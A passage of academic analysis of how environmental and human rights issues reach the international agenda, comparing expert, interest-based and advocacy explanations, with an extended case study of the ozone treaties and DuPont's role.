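Agrawala thinks the climate science of 1985 could have supported at least a bare framework convention straight away. He judges it at least as strong as the ozone science was when governments signed the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than the acid rain science was at the time of the first acid rain treaty, in 1979. He attributes the delay to politics. A serious response would have meant rebuilding the energy supply of most economies, and no group of influential governments was yet pressing for one, whereas such groups had pressed for action on ozone and acid rain.

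### Dimitrov's comparison

Dimitrov (2006), in *Science and international environmental policy*, set out to address the selection problem directly. He complains that research on cooperation covers the agreements governments made and ignores the problems on which they made none. His book therefore compares two problems that have strong treaties, ozone loss and cross-border air pollution, with two that don't, deforestation and the decline of coral reefs.

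Dimitrov also distinguishes between scientific knowledge of a problem's extent, its causes, and the harm it does in other countries. Scientists may know one of these well and another badly. He finds that reliable knowledge of cross-border harm matters a great deal in treaty-making and that the other kinds matter far less.

When governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had an incomplete picture of the damage to the ozone layer. They were still arguing over the cause of the Antarctic hole, and an international panel did not report that ozone was declining worldwide until the following year. Scientists were much surer that a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer, including in countries that had released none of the gases that deplete it.

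Surveys showed where forests were shrinking, and nobody seriously doubted that farming, ranching and logging were causing this, but it was much harder to say how forest loss in one country affected people in another. The best-documented effects, such as soil erosion and the loss of future timber, fell mainly on the country that cut down the trees. From the early 1990s, governments held repeated talks on forests without agreeing on a binding global treaty. The loss of a coral reef also does its clearest damage locally, to fishing, tourism and coastlines, and governments have dealt with reefs mostly through voluntary programmes.

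Dimitrov argues that a government has to know what it would gain from other countries' restraint before it can decide what to offer in return. If a neighbour's logging does it no measurable harm, it has little reason to pay the neighbour to stop, however accurate the maps of the lost forest are. Interests decide whether there will be a treaty, as the sceptics say, but governments need scientists to tell them how much other countries' actions harm them, which is an important part of those interests.

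Four cases cannot settle the matter, and the forest talks faced other obstacles. Brazil and Malaysia, for instance, objected to foreign control over their land and timber, and might have blocked a treaty even if the cross-border harm had been beyond dispute. Climate also fits Dimitrov's argument poorly, because greenhouse gases plainly do harm across borders. He could fairly reply that in 1985 nobody could tell a particular country what harm warming would do to it. But scientists have since learned much more about regional effects, and governments still prefer targets they set themselves, so the cost of action must matter a good deal too.

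### Tame and wicked problems

Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist who has studied both ozone depletion and climate change, thinks they are different kinds of problem. He uses terms from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. A *tame* problem, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, has an identifiable solution, and people can tell when they have reached it. A *wicked* problem, such as crime or unemployment, has no agreed test of success, and governments can manage it well or badly but do not solve it for good.

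In Grundmann's account, ozone was a tame problem. Governments could either regulate the gases or wait, and success meant bringing the chlorine in the atmosphere back down to its earlier level. Technical experts could advise on substitutes for each use. Climate change is a wicked problem because people disagree about both the goal and the means. The goal could be a limit on temperature, carbon dioxide concentration or total emissions. Grundmann lists twelve proposed responses, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to vegan diets and the abolition of capitalism, and notes that many contradict each other. He sees no prospect of a scientific panel settling these disputes and wants people to stop talking loosely about "learning from Montreal".

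He is arguing against what scholars call the linear model, the belief that knowledge leads naturally to policy. The histories of climate and ozone policy are hard to fit to that model. Scientists had studied carbon dioxide and climate since the nineteenth century and had measured the gas continuously since 1958. Research on threats to the ozone layer began in earnest only in the early 1970s, yet governments agreed to binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals before they agreed to any on greenhouse gases. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the model, though the age of a science says little about how certain its findings are or how clearly they identify the victims.

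It is easier to call a problem tame after somebody has solved it. In 1975 nobody could be certain that industry would find affordable substitutes for CFCs in refrigerators, foams and electronics. Grundmann allows that ozone could become a wicked problem if the layer stopped recovering. Solar panels and batteries have also become much cheaper since he wrote, which has made some climate policies easier for governments to accept without any new discovery about the climate.

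Grundmann's argument overlaps with the sceptics' but differs in that a problem could be wicked simply because people wanted different things, even if no powerful industry stood to lose from a solution. Climate has both difficulties, so it cannot show which matters more.

### Interests that depend on the facts

Sceptics explain a government's position by the harm it expects and the costs it faces, but Haas's side can fairly reply that the government often learns both from experts. A country's vulnerability to ozone loss, for example, depends on how much extra ultraviolet light will get through and how many cancers will follow, which no minister can work out unaided. Experts are therefore needed to tell each country which row of Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's table it is in.

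West Germany's government, much like Britain's, had resisted limits on the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain. In 1982, after scientists reported widespread damage to German forests, it became one of the strongest supporters of limits. Its power stations still burned coal, and cleaning up their smoke was still expensive. The worst forecasts for the forests turned out to be wrong, so the government had acted on a belief about the damage.

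A sceptic can accept this and still point out that damage to Scandinavian lakes had not persuaded the West Germans, who acted when they thought their own forests were dying. The scientists gave the government new information about its interests without changing its values. Haas makes a somewhat broader claim, that experts can lead governments to goals they had not meant to pursue.

The sceptics also have to avoid arguing in a circle. If a government signs a treaty, they can always say afterwards that the treaty must have suited it. A researcher can test the claim only by estimating the costs and dangers before looking at what the government did. Even then, one country may contain several conflicting interests. In 1986 the EPA and the Department of Energy worked for the same president but wanted different things, and an observer who knew only that the United States burned a great deal of coal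 and oil could not have predicted the compromise they reached.

Power and cost seem to explain binding limits on emissions better than they explain what reaches the international agenda. American doubts did not keep climate change out of the United Nations. The Maldives spoke about it in the General Assembly in 1987, and Malta introduced a resolution on it the following year. Neither country had much power, but agreeing to discuss the subject cost other governments very little. The convention that governments signed in 1992 left each of them to decide how far to cut its emissions.

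## The view that framing and campaigning decide

In 1958 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to study ritual operations on girls, a practice that most outsiders then called female circumcision. WHO refused the following year, saying the operations were a social and cultural matter outside its competence, although doctors already knew that the cutting could cause bleeding, infection and dangerous births. In 1993 the General Assembly condemned the practice as a form of violence against women, and in 1994 WHO's member states called for its abolition.

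Neither new knowledge nor power explains this change very well. The medical facts had been available for decades, and no great power or large industry stood to gain. But campaigners had renamed the practice "female genital mutilation", which removed the comparison with male circumcision, and African women's groups had taken a leading part in opposing it, which made it harder for governments to dismiss the criticism as foreign. Scholars who stress framing think that a government often knows about a harm for years and acts only when campaigners present it as the government's responsibility and people it trusts support the claim.

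### Four tactics and the boomerang

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the standard account in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), which compares campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They found that advocacy networks, which rarely have money or votes to offer, rely on four tactics.

Argentina under military rule shows how three of these kinds of politics work together. After the coup of 1976, the armed forces abducted thousands of people and denied holding them, and relatives who went to the police and the courts learned nothing. Local groups collected the names of the missing and the dates and places of the abductions, and Amnesty International sent a mission and published a report (*information politics*). Mothers of the missing marched every week outside the presidential palace in white headscarves, an image that foreigners understood at once (*symbolic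 politics*). The campaigners also needed an ally the generals could not ignore (*leverage politics*). In 1978 the United States held up finance for a hydroelectric project, and the junta agreed to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visit.

The fourth tactic, *accountability politics*, means holding a government to its own promises. After the Soviet government signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included commitments on human rights, dissidents set up a group in Moscow to record violations.

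Keck and Sikkink call the route through foreign allies a *boomerang*. A group whose own government will not listen sends its evidence to allies abroad, who press their own governments or an international body to put pressure on the first government.

The Argentine case supports part of this account. The generals probably would not have invited the commission without American pressure. Abductions fell sharply from 1978, but the army had crushed the armed opposition by then, so foreign pressure may deserve less credit for the decline. The boomerang also depends on a powerful ally being willing to act, and sceptics would say that this willingness decides the outcome.

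The boomerang model has had to change since 1998. In *Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito describe a "multiple boomerang", in which groups in several countries press their own governments at the same time. Latin American organisations did this to defend the Inter-American Commission against attacks by governments. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito also warn that nationalist leaders now discredit local groups by pointing to their foreign connections, which makes the original strategy riskier. In the same collection, Amanda Murdie and colleagues map the ties between organisations and find that long-established, well-funded groups in rich northern countries are still the best connected.

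### Which harms attract campaigns

Keck and Sikkink claim that two kinds of issue suit advocacy networks best. One is the denial of legal equality, as under apartheid. The other is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short, clear causal chain connects somebody's action to the injury. A soldier who beats a prisoner causes the injury directly, but the causes of a child's death from malnutrition may include crop prices, land ownership and the national debt, so it is hard to say who should act differently and how.

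Campaigners can shorten a causal chain by choosing which cause to start from. In the 1970s, babies in poor countries were dying after their mothers mixed powdered milk with dirty water. Poverty and bad water supplies were obvious causes, but campaigners concentrated on the companies that advertised the powder, and in 1977 they began a boycott of Nestlé. In 1981, WHO's member states adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against. The code was voluntary and did not improve water supplies.

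A short causal chain between an act and its harm is not enough to make a campaign succeed. Keck and Sikkink describe how Protestant missionaries in colonial Kenya campaigned against female circumcision in the 1920s. The General Assembly condemned the same injury seventy years later, but the missionaries' campaign failed after many Kikuyu came to defend the practice as part of their resistance to British rule. Missionaries also opposed foot-binding in China, and that campaign succeeded after Chinese reformers took it up as a way of strengthening the nation. This comparison is probably the best evidence in the book that a campaign's success depends on who vouches for it as well as on the harm.

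### Gatekeepers

Most research on advocacy covers campaigns that took place, which creates the same selection problem as studying only treaties. In *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), the political scientist Charli Carpenter instead examined an issue that human rights groups had given little attention, the stigma against children born of wartime rape. She held focus groups with humanitarian workers, and her team coded the discussions for signs of each explanation scholars had offered for why advocates adopt an issue. The analysis pointed mainly to relations between networks, such as those for children's rights and women's rights, and less to what happened within any one network.

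Carpenter's next study, *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), dealt with weapons. Campaigns had led to bans on several since the early 1990s, but she counts at least as many comparable weapons that campaigners had neither examined nor condemned. She attributes much of the difference to *gatekeepers*, the organisations with the most connections in a network. Scholars had usually looked instead at governments or at *norm entrepreneurs*, the people who first propose a cause and argue for it.

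Suppose 50 groups work on weapons. One large organisation has regular contact with 40 of them, and a small association of victims has contact with two. If the large organisation takes up the victims' cause, most of the field will hear of it within weeks, and journalists and donors will assume somebody competent has checked the evidence. If it declines, they may assume the evidence is weak. The association can keep publishing reports, but few influential people will read them.

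In an essay for World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why humanitarian groups set out to ban autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist, but not depleted uranium ammunition, which people said was harming thousands. Part of her answer is that Human Rights Watch, one of the best-connected groups in the field, took up autonomous weapons in 2012.

In a later study, *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and her colleagues held focus groups to find out what gatekeepers look for. The participants, who worked for organisations at the centre of advocacy networks, mentioned five sets of factors: the person proposing the issue, the organisation considering it, the wider political situation, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. When they judged particular candidate issues, they referred far more consistently to the last two. In practice,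 an official may ask how many people a cause affects, whether it falls within another organisation's territory, and who else has signed up.

These are the practitioners' own explanations, and people do not always know or admit why they turned something down. An official might find it easier to tell a researcher that an issue belongs to another agency than to say that a major donor would dislike it. Focus groups are a good way to learn which reasons a profession considers respectable, but records of the actual decisions would be better evidence of which reasons led to them.

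### The children born of wartime rape

The focus groups on children born of wartime rape took place in New York, Geneva and Pittsburgh between December 2004 and March 2005. The University of Pittsburgh's *Protecting children born of sexual violence and exploitation in conflict zones* lists 19 participating organisations, including UNICEF, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and Save the Children USA. It cites an estimate by Kai Grieg, a Norwegian researcher, that 500,000 living people had been born of rape or sexual exploitation in war. Families and neighbours often rejected the children as belonging to the enemy. Some were stateless because the law gave citizenship through the father, and relatives killed others soon after birth.

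This issue looks like a strong candidate for a campaign by Keck and Sikkink's criteria, since it involves serious harm to infants. The humanitarian workers generally agreed that the children were especially vulnerable, but almost none could name a programme designed for them.

Some participants thought aid agencies could reach the children through categories they already used, such as separated children. Participants also disagreed about whether a new category should include only children conceived when an army used rape as a weapon, or also children whose fathers were peacekeepers. Several worried that a special programme would do harm, because visits from aid workers could draw attention to children whose neighbours didn't know about their fathers.

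Carpenter's blog post *Where is the Global Attention to Children Born of War?* offers another explanation, that "nobody owns an issue like this". Child protection agencies saw the stigma as a result of sexual violence and assumed women's groups were dealing with it. Specialists in sexual violence concentrated on the mothers and assumed child protection agencies would look after the babies.

UNICEF was the obvious gatekeeper. It commissioned a study in Bosnia that followed up 23 children through social workers and women's groups, and the Pittsburgh researchers expected it to appear in 2005. *UN Ignores Children Born of Rape in War Time*, C-Fam's summary of Carpenter's later book, reports that she persuaded a UNICEF official to fund the study while she was a consultant there, and that UNICEF then withheld it because it feared the reaction of some campaign groups and governments. A UNICEF representative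 also withdrew support from a conference in 2006, saying he "remained to be convinced" that the agency should treat the children as a specific group. C-Fam campaigns against abortion and has long quarrelled with UN agencies, so it had reason to present the episode unfavourably. UNICEF could also have had a good reason for caution, since neighbours might recognise a family from a detailed case history.

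The evidence was thin too. Grieg's group estimated that about 1,000 children had been born of the 1999 violence in East Timor. It took a figure of 100 for one district and multiplied it by ten, because the country had about ten times the district's population. An agency might reasonably want better evidence before acting, but few people collect figures on a group that no agency recognises. *Reintegration of Children Born of Wartime Rape*, a later literature review for the British government, cites work from as late as 2019. It found that policies for these children were still lacking and that people still gave missing data as a reason.

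Despite the earlier refusal, in April 2019 the UN Security Council asked for a report on women who become pregnant through sexual violence in war and on the children they bear. The Secretary-General delivered it in 2022. The children reached the agenda together with their mothers, through the Council's existing work on sexual violence, which was the kind of route some of the practitioners had preferred in 2005. Carpenter's gatekeepers therefore seem able to delay a cause for many years, but a sponsor state with a seat on the Council, in this case Germany, can later bring it onto the agenda by another route.

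### Uncertain facts and disputed duties

The theories of Haas and of Keck and Sikkink partly describe different kinds of problem. Experts tend to lead when officials are unsure of the facts, as with ozone, while campaigners tend to lead when people agree on the facts but disagree about duty, as with landmines. A surgeon or a survivor could speak about an army's duty to give up mines at least as well as a weapons engineer could. Richard Price and Kenneth Rutherford explain the landmine ban largely through this sort of campaigning.

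The kind of problem also affects which evidence persuades people. Experts on an uncertain danger gain trust by using methods that other specialists accept and by admitting what is unknown. Campaigners on a disputed duty are trusted for being close to the victims, and they may weaken their appeal if they qualify it too much.

Many problems involve disputes about both facts and duties. The Argentine generals denied the abductions, so campaigners had to establish the facts before anyone would discuss duties. Those facts were hidden, but witnesses could supply them without a theory of cause and effect. The ozone debate included arguments about duty, such as how much proof a government should demand before restricting an industry, and Karen Litfin argues that the way people presented the science affected the result. In the case of children born of war, practitioners lacked figures and disagreed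 about whether naming the group would help it.

Experts and campaigners may therefore need each other. In *The respectable politics of climate change* (2001), Clair Gough and Simon Shackley argue that environmental organisations had become part of the expert community around the climate negotiations. As well as lobbying, these organisations helped to produce knowledge and design policies.

Campaign groups can gain a good deal by arguing in the experts' terms. Officials who would ignore a march may read a technical paper on emissions trading, and scientists gain allies who know how to reach newspapers and parliaments. But the groups may then find it harder to raise questions those terms leave out, such as whether rich countries owe poor ones compensation.

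The experts run a different risk, which is losing authority with the officials they advise. Cross writes that this happens when an expert community's policy goals do not come from its knowledge. When a climate scientist and a campaigner sign the same statement, a sceptical minister can ask whether the scientist would withdraw it if the evidence changed. Haas uses the same question to separate experts from interest groups, and it is harder to answer when the two have merged.

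Staying apart also has drawbacks. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito describe UN consultations on business and human rights where one camp defended a set of voluntary principles and another demanded a binding treaty. Each camp spent much of its energy attacking the other's approach.

### What framing predicts beforehand

A winning campaign's slogan or photograph is weak evidence that framing decided the outcome, because such explanations are easy to find in hindsight and losing campaigns had slogans and photographs too. A fair test would ask people who did not know the outcomes to score a list of harms on injury, vulnerability and length of causal chain, then compare their scores with what governments did.

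Small arms and climate change fit poorly with the idea that a short causal chain helps an issue reach the agenda. Rifles and pistols killed far more people than landmines did in the 1990s, and the causal chain from trigger to wound is very short. Campaigners pressed for controls, but a UN conference in 2001 produced only a non-binding programme against the illegal trade in small arms. The sceptics' explanation works better here, since every army and police force needs guns. Climate change has an extremely long causal chain but still reached the agenda, with scientists doing much of the early work.

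Defenders of this view could answer that the issue of children born of rape lacked a suitable villain, because the people who rejected the children were often relatives, and sometimes mothers who were victims themselves. That is plausible, but campaigners managed to present genital cutting as violence even though older women who had been through it often arranged it for their daughters and granddaughters. If defenders can count the same feature as an obstacle in one case and overlook it in another, their theory does not predict much.

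Carpenter's version is easier to test, because a researcher can record when a large organisation adopts a cause and see what happens next. According to a review in E-International Relations, the main argument of her book *"Lost" Causes* is that merit does not decide which issues become international norms. But gatekeepers may choose causes they expect to succeed. If Human Rights Watch avoids campaigning against weapons that the great powers are determined to keep, its choices will match the later treaties even if its support makes no difference.

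The most useful cases are refusals that had little to do with a cause's chances of success. The cause of children born of war comes close. Child protection agencies and women's groups each thought the issue belonged to the other, and it stalled before most governments had been asked for anything. But if C-Fam's account is right, UNICEF was already considering how governments would react.

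## The ozone layer: did science or industry bring the treaty?

Scholars on every side of the argument have used the ozone treaties as evidence. Sceptics of expert influence point out that the largest manufacturer of CFCs publicly supported international limits a year before governments agreed on any. The scholars mostly agree on what happened, so the order of events matters a good deal in judging between their explanations.

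### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, which made them ideal for refrigerators, foams and spray cans. They are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up that holds most of the world's ozone. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which releases the chlorine to react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Over Antarctica the loss is much faster, because reactions on frozen cloud particles convert these compounds into forms that sunlight breaks apart in spring, freeing the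 chlorine again.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning in *Nature* |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| About 1980 | DuPont, the largest producer, stops looking for substitutes |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
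| September 1986 | DuPont says it would support an international limit on CFCs |
| November 1986 | The United States proposes eliminating most CFCs in stages |
| September 1987 | Governments agree the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses beyond Antarctica, and DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 |
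| 1992 | They bring the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries |

The British scientist James Lovelock had already detected CFCs in the air with an instrument he designed. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he assumed they were harmless and valued them mainly as something for his instrument to measure. Molina and Rowland asked where the gases would end up. Their paper got little publicity until they presented it to the American Chemical Society that September.

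The industry first responded by attacking the science. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls this a "tried and tested strategy of denial and resistance", and later campaigns to cast doubt on science used it again. An aerosol industry group arranged an American tour for Richard Scorer, a British professor who called the theory "utter nonsense". Others suggested that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the stratosphere than spray cans did. Some of the objections were reasonable in 1975, since nobody had yet observed the predicted reactions in the stratosphere, and the manufacturers also paid for university research that helped to test them. DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

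Many Americans had already given up aerosols by the time of the 1978 ban, so it mostly confirmed a change that was under way. The European Community did much less. In 1980 it told members to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent from the 1976 level and to build no new production capacity.

The forecasts then became less alarming. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 per cent. The calculations were difficult because the stratosphere is complex. Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light, of which most models included about 150 or fewer. The forecasts also depended on guesses about future sales, which chemists could not predict. Haas cites projections in which 2.5 per cent annual growth in emissions caused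 90 per cent more harm to health than 1.2 per cent growth. Over a century, emissions would rise nearly twelvefold at the higher rate and a little more than triple at the lower.

The negotiations for the Vienna Convention did not settle much either. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on CFCs in aerosols, which most of them already had. The European Community proposed its own existing cap on production capacity, which left its factories plenty of room to expand output. Each side wanted a treaty that would require changes mainly from the other, much as the sceptics' theory predicts.

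Two months after the Vienna Convention was signed, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the early 1970s to about 200 in 1984. (According to NOAA, 100 Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick.) No model had predicted such a loss.

The talks on binding limits began in December 1986 and went quickly by diplomatic standards. In April 1987 UNEP brought together scientists who ran competing models and had them test the same set of possible controls. Their results agreed well enough for Tolba, UNEP's head, to tell delegates that opponents could no longer hide behind scientific disagreement. Some luck also helped. Haas notes that the European Community first worked out its position in a committee of the previous, current and next holders of its six-month presidency.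 Britain resisted strong controls, and once it had left this smaller committee, the remaining members could support stricter ones. Britain could still block them in the full committee.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then required cuts of 20 and then 50 per cent by the end of the 1990s, with ten extra years for developing countries. The Americans had proposed defining consumption as production plus imports, minus exports and any amount destroyed. Negotiators also kept limits on production, because Europe exported a great deal and the two measures affected each side differently.

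### Scientists in office

The network that Haas described included Molina, Rowland and Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone. It influenced governments largely through members who held official posts. Robert Watson managed NASA's research on the upper atmosphere and organised the main international assessment. Richard Benedick, a career diplomat, led the American delegation, and Tolba's agency convened the talks and drafted texts for them. Other members worked at the EPA, which was preparing American regulations at the same time.

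Haas based his study on more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and on files from UNEP and the State Department. He concludes that the network's members sometimes persuaded individual officials and sometimes took control of the channels through which governments made decisions. Most important, in his view, the network changed the conduct of the United States and DuPont, which altered the situation every other government and company faced. Benedick's own history, *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), gives a similar account. He stresses that governments acted on a danger that was still theoretical, and credits close work between scientists and diplomats.

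Benedick and Tolba had obvious reasons to remember it that way. If Haas counts the chief American negotiator and the head of UNEP as members of the network, its influence over the American delegation and UNEP is partly true by definition. He needs to show that the two men took their positions because of beliefs they shared with the chemists, and that other people in the same posts would have acted differently. The second claim is plausible, because the Reagan administration was badly split. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, had the same evidence as Benedick and held a more senior post, but newspapers reported in 1987 that he preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty.

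The network was less detached than the word "expert" may suggest. One scientist, who worked with a non-governmental organisation, told Haas that the opposing groups were "Martians … with a different standard of values". The remark at least supports Haas's claim that members shared values as well as data.

Britain had excellent atmospheric scientists, including the three who had found the ozone hole, but they had few allies in the departments that negotiated the treaty. British policy changed in 1988, after the government's scientific review group published its second report on the ozone layer. Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, took up the issue that autumn, and in March 1989 her government hosted an international conference in London that urged faster cuts. By then ICI, the main British producer, had also begun investing in substitutes, so the change fits both Haas's explanation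 and the industrial one.

### DuPont and the market for substitutes

DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, by Falkner's figures. It revived the programme in 1986, before there was a treaty. It spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any competitor. Its statement in 1986 broke the industry's united position. Many observers at the time suspected the company of using a treaty to create a market it expected to win.

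Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell developed this suspicion into a general argument in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994). They argue that regulation usually struggles when a few companies pay for it and the public shares the benefit, because the companies have more reason to fight. Regulation is much more stable when the regulated companies can profit from it. CFCs were cheap, mature products with many manufacturers. The substitutes would cost several times as much, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were still on sale. A legal limit on CFCs would push customers towards the new chemicals, which only a handful of large companies could develop. DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs, since they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

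The small number of companies helped. The five that Grundmann lists, in four countries, dominated production, so a government could find out what its industry would accept by talking to one or two of them. DuPont also wanted an international rule because it could expect American restrictions that its European competitors would escape. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 to force it to regulate CFCs. Senator John Chafee's 1987 bills added to the pressure. At a hearing, Chafee asked Benedick whether the bills had strengthened his negotiating position, and Haas records that Benedick said they had.

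This explains why DuPont moved before ICI or the French company Atochem, which Falkner says opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. All three had access to the same science. But a substitute that costs several times as much is worth making only if governments are likely to restrict the original, so DuPont's commercial interest depended on an existing threat of regulation. That threat came from the scientists' findings and from campaigners who took the findings to court. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when forecasts of ozone loss fell and the political threat faded. If the market for substitutes had been attractive without that threat, the company would have had no reason to stop.

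DuPont did not have a replacement for CFCs ready in 1986. Falkner reports that in 1988 the industry still did not expect to make HFC-134a, the leading replacement in refrigerators, on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont announced that it would start by the end of 1990. Governments had therefore agreed to halve CFC consumption before they knew whether the most difficult uses had a replacement, though they knew that many countries could make much of the cut by ending the use of CFCs in spray cans, as Americans had done.

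DuPont's reversal in March 1988 is hard to explain by commercial interest alone. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists organised by Watson, reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere, by about 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The market for substitutes had not changed in those three weeks. DuPont's main adviser on CFCs, Mack McFarland, was an atmospheric scientist, so the company could assess the panel's findings itself.

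Falkner's evidence is strongest for the years after 1987, when he thinks companies held "technological power". Governments never seriously considered running their own research on substitutes, so they depended on the industry to tell them which cuts were feasible. The 1987 protocol left out HCFCs, which are similar to CFCs but destroy less ozone. Producers quickly expanded their output of HCFC-22, even though scientists warned in 1988 that it might soon become unacceptable. National positions then followed company strategy. DuPont had invested in both HCFCs and chlorine-free HFCs, while ICI moved more decisively to HFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs and the United States was more reluctant, nearly the reverse of their positions on CFCs a few years before.

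### What the treaty was worth to the United States

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, gives an explanation that depends less on DuPont. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) he argues that the United States led the way because its own officials expected enormous benefits at a small cost. He relies on these EPA estimates, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Net benefit |
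|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

With the protocol, each dollar spent would bring about $170 in benefits, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. If the United States acted alone, each dollar would still bring about $65. On these figures, it had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, so it did not need to fear that they would take advantage of it. It also wanted a treaty because, as the difference between the two rows shows, getting other countries to join was worth another $2,202 billion to Americans and added nothing to American costs.

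Most of the people who would benefit had not been born, so the total benefit depends on how much weight an economist gives to the future. A benefit worth $1 million in eighty years counts as about $205,000 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, and about $4,500 at 7 per cent. But even if the EPA had overstated the protocol's benefits a hundredfold, the true figure would be almost $36 billion, still well above the cost.

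The full analysis came too late to have caused the American proposal of November 1986, but it probably reflects what officials were hearing during the negotiations. Benedick recalls that in 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs of controls with the deaths they would prevent, found strongly in favour of controls, and helped to end the dispute inside the administration. President Reagan approved a strong negotiating position that June. Sunstein can therefore explain why an administration hostile to regulation, and not especially sympathetic to environmental scientists, overruled its own sceptics, a decision that is awkward for both Haas and Falkner.

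Sunstein's explanation works less well for Europe. Britain and France also had large populations at risk of skin cancer, so a similar calculation would presumably have favoured controls there, but their governments resisted them. His argument about national interest also relies on experts at nearly every step, because the estimates had to come from atmospheric models, medical research and an agency willing to put them together.

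### The hole as an image

In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin disputes the idea that growing scientific certainty persuaded governments. The most widely used forecasts of ozone loss were lower in 1985 than in 1979, and scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, shifting winds or the solar cycle had caused the Antarctic hole, so the negotiators agreed in 1987 to leave the hole out of their calculations.

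Litfin thinks the ozone hole still affected the negotiators. People could picture a hole in a shield far more easily than a small percentage loss late in the next century. NASA's satellite had recorded the same low values as Farman's team, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. After checking them, NASA's scientists produced coloured maps with a large dark patch over the pole. In Litfin's account, the discovery made it reasonable to argue for precaution, meaning action before proof, because the atmosphere had evidently changed in a way experts had not expected.

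She also describes people she calls *knowledge brokers*, who translate research into terms officials can use. At the EPA, some of them shifted the discussion from ozone loss, for which models gave different predictions, to the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere. CFCs last for decades, so chlorine would keep rising even if emissions were frozen. Agency staff calculated that the world would have to cut emissions by about 85 per cent just to hold CFC levels steady. That figure did not depend on a forecast of ozone loss, and it made the 50 per cent cut in the protocol look moderate.

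The dates support her on one important point, that the proof that the hole was man-made came too late to affect the first treaty, though it did affect the later bans on CFCs. Aircraft flying from southern Chile into the polar vortex in August and September 1987 measured high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was disappearing. One of the most informative flights took place on 16 September, the day governments signed the protocol. In October the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told the Senate, as Haas notes, that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial gases were largely responsible.

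It is much harder to show that the image influenced the negotiators, because they had other reasons for concern. These included renewed growth in CFC sales after the recession of the early 1980s and measurements showing that CFC levels in the air had almost doubled in ten years. Litfin's argument about how the same data were presented is stronger, since a delegate who heard "2 to 4 per cent less ozone" would probably have wanted a different treaty from one who heard "85 per cent fewer emissions".

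### The panels and the adjustment procedure

Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the most detailed history of the negotiations, that in the mid-1980s governments finally had one assessment they all trusted. In the previous decade, national panels had published different estimates in quick succession, and each side could quote the one that suited it. The assessment that Watson organised with the World Meteorological Organization and other agencies, published in three volumes in 1986, involved about 150 scientists from several countries. After that, a government could still oppose controls, but it could not easily say that its own scientists disagreed.

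Parson gives still more weight to what happened after 1987. The protocol requires its parties to review the controls at least every four years on the basis of expert advice. Three panels now provide that advice, covering atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and technology and economics. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has committees for different uses of the chemicals, and many committee members are engineers from companies that use the chemicals.

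Electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113 and thought they needed it, partly because American military contracts required it. Engineers on the relevant committee compared what their companies were trying. Some companies had switched to a cleaner based on compounds from citrus peel, and others had found ways to solder that left nothing to clean off. The panel could then tell governments that the industry could stop using CFC-113 much sooner than anyone had said in 1987, and companies that had been waiting could copy methods that already worked.

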